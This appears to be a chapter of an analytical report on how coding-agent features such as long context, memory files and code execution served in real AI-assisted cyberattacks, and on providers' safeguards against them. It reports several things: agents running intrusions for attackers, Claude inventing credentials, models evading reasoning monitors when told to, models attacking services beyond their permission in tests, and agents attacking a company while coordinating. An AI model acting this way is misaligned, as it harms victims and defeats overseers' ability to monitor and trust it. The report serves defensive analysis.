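Products that people buy for ordinary work usually combine the features that a trial would switch on and off one at a time. Anyone who subscribes to a coding agent, including a criminal, may get a long context window, compaction, stored instructions and the ability to run code.

### What the products offer

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models with stated context windows of about a million tokens. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* covers the model that OpenAI released on 17 November. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from a comparison that AI Toolbox checked in October. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* covers models that Anthropic has since replaced. For the open-weight model Qwen3.6, the table gives the largest window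 Lewis used when he tested it on programming tasks.

| Model | Context window in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | TrustList, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | AI Toolbox, October 2026 |
| Qwen3.6 (open-weight) | 262,144 | Lewis, 2026 |

For both Astra models, at most 922,000 of these tokens can be input. The remaining 128,000 are the longest reply the model can give.

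Using the whole window is expensive. TrustList gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, which doubles for all input in a request of more than 272,000 tokens. A request of 272,000 tokens would cost about $2.18. One of 900,000 would cost $14.40, or 72 cents if all of it came from OpenAI's cache. An agent sends a request at every turn, so its operator has a good reason to compact the history long before the window is full.

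The context window is a property of the model, while the other features mostly come from the software around it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to add a scaffold that supplies them. The large companies sell the model and the software together. OpenAI offers its new models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding agent Codex and through an interface for developers, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. CometAPI, a reseller, lists a code interpreter and a hosted command line among the tools for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers using GPT-6.2 Astra can also try a test version of a feature that hands work to other agents.

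Anthropic's products combine these features. Anthropic recommends server-side compaction as the main way to manage context in long conversations and agent work, and it also offers ways to clear old tool results. Claude Code runs programs from the user's terminal and reads CLAUDE.md, a project file in which users describe how they want it to work.

Claude Code reads this file in every session, so it also works as a simple form of memory. If the retailer in the earlier example had written in it that order amounts up to 2014 are in pence, the agent would still have had that detail at step 54, even if it had summarised step 4 badly. But this only works if someone knows in advance that the detail matters.

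### Ordinary and defensive uses

Programmers use long windows mainly to work on large bodies of code. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, the German version of its announcement, suggests loading an entire code base, thousands of pages of contracts or the full record of a long-running agent. Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for developers, recommends putting all the text into the window by default. This is convenient, but in some tests models became less accurate as their context grew.

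With memory and instruction files, a programmer doesn't have to explain a weeks-long project again each morning. Code execution lets an agent test its own corrections, as in the postage example. Compaction keeps such work going when the history gets too long, but customers complain about what it loses. One told Anthropic that Claude Code could use more than 100,000 tokens searching logs and source code, and that compaction then removed the details, so "you're debugging in circles".

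Another customer raised its window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall, even though a longer history means re-sending more tokens at every turn. Before the change, the agent may have been losing facts to compaction and using tokens to search for them again. But Anthropic chose these comments to promote its product, and neither customer says how large the improvement was.

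Defenders have much the same difficulty as intruders, since a minor alert on Monday may make sense only after a strange login on Thursday. A customer that uses Claude to investigate security incidents told Anthropic that the longer context window keeps "every entity, signal, and working theory in view" from the first alert to the repair. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data collected on one of the attacks described below. Anthropic encourages security teams to try AI for detecting threats, finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. XBOW's agents and AISI's search for weaknesses in its own research platform are also defensive uses, although the agents act as an attacker would.

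A feature list therefore doesn't show whether a product is defensive or offensive. An agent that reads a company's code, records weaknesses in it and tests them is doing a security audit if the company asked for it.

### The data-extortion case of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000.

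The attacker relied most clearly on code execution and the instruction file. Claude Code ran operations inside the victims' networks, and in every session CLAUDE.md supplied the attacker's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. One person could therefore handle many victims consistently without repeating the instructions. Within those instructions, Claude made many decisions, including what data to take and how much money to demand.

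Compaction may also have contributed. Anthropic reproduces a simulated session summary with separate headings for the attacker's aims, the main target and technical notes. It looks like what an agent writes when it compacts its history, though Anthropic doesn't describe it that way. Anthropic doesn't say how long the context window was or how much of it the attacker used.

Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the work the attacker did personally, and it gives very little information about failures. Some early attempts to avoid detection failed, and the simulated summary lists abandoned targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets the real attacker abandoned or why, and 17 victims out of 20 attempts would suggest much more skill than 17 out of 2,000. The attacker scanned thousands of remote-access systems, but scanning a system is far short of trying to break into it.

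### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-known case is an operation by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

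The group built a framework that ran several copies of Claude Code on separate tasks, using standard security tools instead of custom malware. The framework tracked each attack's progress and combined results from different sessions. Claude also kept structured notes on the services it found, the credentials it collected and the data it took. With these records, operators could resume an operation after a break, even days later, or hand it over to one another.

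So external memory and code execution were both useful in this campaign. The evidence for long context is much weaker, because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the context window. Good records may even have reduced the need for a long window, since a new session could start from the notes instead of the full history.

Like Incalmo, the framework keeps the state of the attack in ordinary software, which may have given its model a similar advantage. People also reviewed the results at important points, which Incalmo's tests did not allow, so the group's successes don't show what the model could have done alone.

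Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to keep. Two examples give a sense of the time involved:

| Part of the operation | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
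| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

By these figures, people accounted for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time. The overall estimate of 10% to 20% is higher, perhaps because it includes choosing targets and starting each campaign.

Neither figure measures how much the operation depended on people. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. An agent may make thousands of requests while scanning a network, whereas a person's decision to go ahead takes only one. If a bad decision at that point would have ruined the operation, 10% greatly understates the importance of the human contribution. The estimate also seems to leave out the time spent building the framework.

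Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are particularly harmful in a system with good memory. If Claude wrote a false credential into its notes, it would treat the credential as established in the next session, just as a false entry could mislead the agents in the tests of structured records. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

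A handful of successes among 30 targets is not a high rate. If a handful means five, the group got into one in six. But we don't know how seriously it attacked the others, whether it was still working on them when Anthropic banned the accounts, or how well those targets defended themselves.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises five of them.

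| Case | Features the attackers used | What people did | What failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group | Saved target lists, credentials and instructions; parallel agents; code execution | Developed the tools, read the results and took part in some intrusions | About 50 targets, but only three clear compromises described |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Reusable instructions for automated work; code execution | Made each targeting decision and revised the instructions | Security products detected some of its tools |
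| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Agents that explored systems, wrote code and ran it | Set general goals and extorted the victims | One operator exposed parts of his own infrastructure |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | A file for each target; parallel agents; code execution | Defined the targets and sought payment | Never gained access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
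| GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist | A framework that managed several agents; code execution | One person ran the campaign | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets |

All five depended on code execution. GTG-10007 provides the best evidence on memory. Its operators, two of them university students, saved the state of the campaign between sessions so that each new session could start with everything the group had learned. Some of its agents also searched for new vulnerabilities or collected public documents while the operators were away. The research on network equipment produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" new vulnerabilities in one month. Agents are often wrong about their own findings, so some of these may not be real.

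The ShinyHunters cases suggest why someone would want an agent even for familiar kinds of theft. In one, the attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Operators often understood little about the system they had entered and left the agent to work out where the valuable data was.

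GTG-50020 is the most useful case for seeing where agents were not enough, because most of the other accounts include far more detail on what the attackers achieved than on what they attempted. The attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly to each. The attacker wanted to reach an unreleased version of Claude and tried more than a dozen ways to do so, but none worked.

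All five operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Attackers evidently didn't need the strongest models, so these cases may understate what they could do with the best systems of late 2026. The lack of recorded misuse on Fable and Mythos may also reflect stronger restrictions on those models, or misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

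Agents can also share a memory without a criminal directing them. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and exchanged information through a common message board.

### Patterns in 832 banned accounts

Misuse looks less dramatic in a larger data set. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

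About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, making this the most common activity. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement. Most of these attackers therefore used code output more to write programs than to carry out an intrusion in a loop. Long context and memory probably mattered less than they would in an intrusion, because writing a single program requires fewer facts from earlier steps.

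In the second half of the year, attackers asked for somewhat more help with exploring accounts and copying data, and somewhat less with developing tools. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. The risk score also includes Anthropic's judgement of how much Claude contributed to the harm, so it measures concern rather than the number of successful attacks.

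Four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, but this sample can't show that code execution attracts criminals or makes them more effective. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the methods, and an agent's record of commands and results probably contains more detail than a chat, so Claude Code may be overrepresented. We would also need to know how many legitimate users choose Claude Code, because 80% may be unremarkable if most people who do security work with Claude use it.

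Accounts that used only the chatbot, only the developer interface or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. Chatbot users normally have to run code by hand, so this seems to be some evidence against the importance of code execution. The evidence is limited because a person who asks a chatbot for dangerous malware can receive a high score without ever using it. A moderate difference may also have been hard to detect, since only a fifth of the accounts were outside Claude Code.

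GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 of the catalogued methods, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the framework that linked the methods into one operation. Their explanation fits the earlier tests, in which agents with the same model but very different scaffolds got very different results. But it is a judgement about one exceptional case, and the score partly reflects how Anthropic viewed the attack.

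### What cases can show without a count of failures

These cases show that attackers used agents in real networks, some of them successfully, which simulated ranges can't show. The victims were working organisations with whatever staff, old machines and defences they had. The cases also show that attackers found instruction files, saved notes and code execution useful enough to build operations around them.

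The recorded cases of misuse don't give a success rate. Calculating one requires the number of serious attempts as well as successes, and a company doesn't notice every attempt. Suppose 1,000 people try to break into a network with an agent and 50 succeed, a success rate of 5%. Successful operations last longer and do more that looks suspicious, so the company might notice half of them but only a tenth of the failures. It would then have records of 25 successes and 95 failures, an apparent success rate of 21%. If it published only the ten most striking cases, readers might see no failures.

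Anthropic's published cases may also understate attackers' skill, because attackers careful enough to avoid detection may be better than average. Anthropic also can't see what people do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own machines. It says its published cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. GTG-50029's 14 successes among 42 targets are therefore evidence about that activist but not about activists in general.

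Measuring uplift would also require data on attacks made without a model. Anthropic believes that several of the 2026 campaigns would previously have needed a team of skilled operators. This is plausible, particularly for the single activist who handled dozens of targets in a month-long campaign that ran on stolen access keys. But ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts before these cases, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched machines and fraudulent messages, as criminals have for years. Comparing a group's speed and number of victims before and after it adopted agents would be a start, although groups also change in other ways.

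Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrators' accounts and watch for suspicious activity, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. He was commenting on AISI's Zero Energy tests, which he did not consider evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. GTG-1002 doesn't settle that question either, because Anthropic gives no details of how the victims' own defences performed.

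All of these accounts of misuse come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic can see the requests and replies, which victims and outside investigators normally can't, but it also has an interest in how the cases are reported. A dramatic case shows that its detection works and supports its argument that defenders need Claude too, while a detailed account of missed attacks would be embarrassing. The admission that Claude invented credentials is more convincing because it is less flattering to the product.

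The amount of outside evidence varies between the cases. The November 2025 account of GTG-1002 names no victims and includes no technical traces that others could search for. The 2026 report includes such traces for several groups. Anthropic also notes that in July Microsoft had published its own account of a method GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware. Microsoft's account supports part of Anthropic's but doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

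None of these cases shows how much any one feature helped the attacker. An attacker who used saved notes might have succeeded with a longer context window instead, or might have failed without either. Anthropic could use its existing logs to record, for each banned account, whether the agent ran code, how often it compacted its history, and whether a successful late step used a fact from a stored note. If Anthropic published those figures for both failed and successful operations, readers could see which features successful attackers used more, though the difference may only reflect that better attackers are better at using them.

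## Safeguards and control of access

The attackers in Anthropic's reports used features that programmers also depend on, so a provider can't remove those features without damaging ordinary work. Lewis's tests suggest that a cap on context would make models much less useful to programmers. An attacker could recover some of the lost capability with a better scaffold. External memory is even harder to withdraw, because it can be a text file on the user's computer. Code execution is also harder to withdraw when an agent runs programs from the user's terminal, as Claude Code does.

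Providers therefore mostly leave the features in place. Instead, they try to control what people use them for and who may use a model for the riskiest work.

### Five places to intervene

The company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on individual messages. It can also review whole sessions, review an account's activity over weeks or months, and check who a customer is before allowing sensitive work.

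| Point of control | What it sees | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The text in the model's context | Whether the user has permission | Refusals of authorised work |
| Classifiers on single messages | One request or reply | A purpose spread over many messages | Paused and blocked replies, especially in long tasks |
| Review of a session | The order of requests, tool calls and results | Related work in other sessions | Delays, and a stored record |
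| Review of an account | Repeated refusals and links between sessions | Work on other accounts or with other companies' models | Long storage of private work, and mistaken bans |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is and what work they have declared | What an approved person does later, and stolen accounts | Waiting, paperwork and exclusion |

OpenAI combines all five. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of security tests designed to defeat refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not be enough to stop a persistent user, such as the participants in RAND's trial who kept asking after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For Sol, the chance would be 99.5%.

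OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard in its repeated-attack tests, which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and each failed attempt is a signal that other safeguards can detect. Ten refusals in an afternoon may be more informative about an account than any single request.

The AI-security company NeuralTrust summarises how the classifiers work in GPT-5.6. One kind reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If their pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to continue. Another monitor uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about security or biology, then passes them to a slower model that judges whether a reply breaks the rules. This saves computing time because the slower model reads only the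 conversations passed to it.

False alarms are a particular problem for agents. If a classifier wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000, it interrupts about 1% of ten-message chats and about 50% of 700-turn agent runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

Some of these interruptions come from a different monitor, which checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

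This monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, but the reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. According to the system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at this in some tests. When the reasoning leaves out such information, a reviewer can still check the tool calls but has to infer their purpose.

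### Why a long task can look harmless

In a normal week, a system administrator might ask a model to list the machines on a network, explain what a certain account is allowed to do, write a script that copies a folder, and find out why the script failed on one server. Whether such requests form part of an intrusion depends mainly on whose network it is and what the person does next, and a single message may not show either.

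Several weak signs of malicious use can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious sessions are twice as likely as others to contain a particular kind of request. One such request raises the odds of malice from 1:999 to 2:999, which is still very low. But if a session contains ten such signs and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about even. A classifier that judges each message separately can't combine the signs this way, so its estimate for any one message stays at 2:999 or below.

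However, the ten signs are not really independent, because an authorised penetration tester may produce all of them. Reviewing whole sessions should therefore help a provider tell an intruder from an ordinary programmer, but it may not help much to distinguish an intruder from a tester, because their records can look almost the same. The main difference is that the tester has the owner's permission, and identity checks address this more directly than a better classifier would.

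OpenAI's system card describes the same difficulty in conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intent. One of OpenAI's safeguards for these conversations combines warning signs from several of them. For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its security safeguards use context from other conversations, and it gives the systems that monitor high-risk users more context.

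A reviewer can lose context in some of the same ways as an agent. Each request normally contains much of the session, but after compaction it contains only a summary, which may leave out the step that would have revealed the session's purpose. A provider that has kept the earlier requests can check them. These records also help investigators link sessions after an attack is discovered, and may help a wrongly blocked customer show that their work was legitimate.

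The record of a security audit may contain a company's source code, its passwords and a list of unrepaired weaknesses, so a stored copy would be valuable to an intruder. Some customers therefore want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its vetted-access programme, approval doesn't include this arrangement. Customers with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing before they can use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

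A provider could reduce the risk by storing only a warning score from each session. That would expose much less, but nobody could later check whether the warning was right.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets how strict a model's safeguards must be according to its capability level. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI defines a model's cybersecurity capability as "High" if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems.

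A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The second condition for High is about uplift, so the model only has to help someone, while both conditions for Critical are about what it can do alone. Neither level refers to a context window or a type of memory, but OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the scaffold matters to the assessment.

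| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| February | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first model at that level |
| March | Applies the safeguards for High to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |

OpenAI made the first decision as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the threshold. In August, the company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

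Astra's designation rested on several tests. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

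These were OpenAI's own assessments, but AISI's later Zero Energy test partly supports the designation, although nobody was defending that simulated network.

The public version of Astra can review code for security problems but refuses to write programs that demonstrate an attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI refuses more types of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It initially limited Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak.

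### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes the project as giving vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block.

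| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions for individuals | Vetted users |
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking of repairs | Advanced security testing and controlled vulnerability research | Cyber defence |
| Models | General models, some with fewer refusals | The same models, plus specialised security models | Claude Mythos Preview |

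OpenAI lets customers use both Daybreak tiers only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) lists identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations among the conditions. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval, and by default customers can use it through the API only from approved networks.

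The rules have become stricter for the strongest models. In August, OpenAI offered Red to individuals as well as organisations, but by the end of November individuals could no longer apply. Only organisations approved for Red got fewer refusals from Astra, although OpenAI had said in September that access through Blue would follow the first tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also requires Red.

An internal test from August measured how often models respond to advanced requests, such as those involving chains of attacks, and its results show how much difference the tiers can make.

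| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol but left its trained refusals in place. Since the completion rate hardly changed, the trained refusals must have been enough to block nearly all of these requests. Blue may still help considerably with everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a similar result from a later test, in which Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

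The strongest published results come from OpenAI's own researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that they used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity. In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working attacks for 948 of them, 588 of which were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system.

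These numbers show what the model can do, but they give little evidence of how much vetted customers gain from the programme. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, one such customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. He also said that it "tracks complex state better", which suggests that keeping track of findings matters to defenders too. But OpenAI selected his comments for its launch, and they don't compare the model with an ordinary one used by the same team.

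NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Counts like these can't show which company's programme is better, because they depend on the software examined, the money spent and what each company considers serious, and because a vulnerability remains useful to attackers until the fix reaches the affected machines.

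### Early access, exclusion and leakage

OpenAI's main argument for vetted access is that if attackers will eventually have models this capable, defenders should have them first and use the head start to find and fix weaknesses. Its cybersecurity action plan says the aim is to equip trusted defenders "faster than adversaries can adapt".

Defenders gain more from a head start when they can make repairs quickly. By early November, OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to software maintainers with proposed fixes, and other fixes were still in progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the bug hunt in Linux cost $1.2 million. If so, the 948 working attacks cost an average of about $1,270 each to find and demonstrate. The volunteers and companies maintaining the software may need much longer to check each repair than the model needed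 to find the fault.

AISI's search for weaknesses in its own research platform partly supports early access. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, and AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that every model tested found something worth repairing. This also means defenders can achieve a lot without the most restricted models. The easiest method to set up, in which a model read the source code, produced the most serious warnings but also the most exaggerated ones. Only experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took the most staff time. An organisation without such engineers may gain little from access to a better model.

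Many defenders nevertheless find the restrictions too tight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The programme's rules also forbid using Daybreak for outside customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. This could affect small organisations that leave their security to a contractor. OpenAI is spending $1 billion on a programme that partly subsidises access for public agencies and essential services with limited resources.

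How strong this objection is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted model. If they are nearly as good, withholding the restricted model does little to stop attackers and mostly inconveniences defenders. If they are far behind, restrictions prevent more harm, but excluded defenders also lose more.

An approved employee might misuse the model, or a criminal might take over an approved account. A model with fewer refusals may also go beyond the agreed scope on its own. In an OpenAI test designed to draw models into attacking a service they had no permission to access, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked it in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, both without extra safety instructions. These figures have had little independent checking.

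Developers can also copy a model's capabilities by training another model on its output, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the new model may learn the skills without inheriting the safeguards. A model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for distillation. In OpenAI's tests, the average success rate of automated attempts to recover this reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. But even harmless answers about coding and defence may teach skills that also apply to attacks, so restricting access to security tools can't remove this risk entirely.

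PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* makes the more basic criticism that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, then two weeks later put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale with, in the article's view, comparable abilities. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to AISI's test results by saying that the institute had tested a pre-release version. The public version has stricter safeguards, and customers need further vetting for wider access.

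PYMNTS is therefore wrong to treat the two products as equivalent, but the difference between them depends on how reliable the safeguards are. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem.

### Models that anyone can download

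Classifiers, session monitoring and account bans run on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives its parameters and runs them elsewhere, so the provider never sees the requests and can't interrupt them. The only safeguards that come with the model are its trained refusals, which a person who has the parameters can often remove. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies if a serious risk becomes apparent later.

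AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to match frontier models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks and on its cyber ranges, and found that safeguards barely interfered.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
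| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because DeepSeek did worse on The Last Ones than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

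On that range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan, so it is unclear whether better memory would have helped.

The gap in ability between the best models and the models behind them can also grow while the gap in months shrinks. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that their horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of the models behind them. If it doubles every 79 days, the middle of AISI's later range, the same lag means that it is 2.9 to 6.5 times as long.

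Both open-weight models were cheaper to run than the Claude models they matched.

| Comparison | Claude model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| A range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, about $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
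| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. Those runs would be good value on tasks where DeepSeek sometimes succeeds, but they would achieve little on a network where it always gets stuck at the same step. The short-task prices cover only tasks that were easy for both models.

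These are all prices that the developers advertise for using the models on their own servers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and ban them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. To avoid all monitoring, an attacker needs private hardware, and large models with long contexts need a lot of memory. That is a real obstacle for a lone novice but probably a minor one for a state or a well-funded criminal group.

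Private hosting is useful to defenders too. A company that doesn't want another firm to store a record of its security weaknesses can run an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider can then change or withdraw the model.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI does not predict this, and cautions that its results can't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. However, Kimi-K3 has since outperformed GLM-5.2 on RangeBench, so GLM-5.2 may no longer be the best guide to what open-weight models can do.

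### What the NCSC expects and recommends

Even before open-weight models catch up, defenders have little time to react when a vulnerability becomes public. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's NCSC says that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within days, and it is almost certain that AI will make them faster still. It sees only a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for defence by 2027. It therefore expects a divide between systems that keep up with the threat and a large number that become more vulnerable. It is particularly concerned about poorly protected industrial equipment.

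RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across essential services. Defenders could address these vulnerabilities now, without waiting for access to a restricted model.

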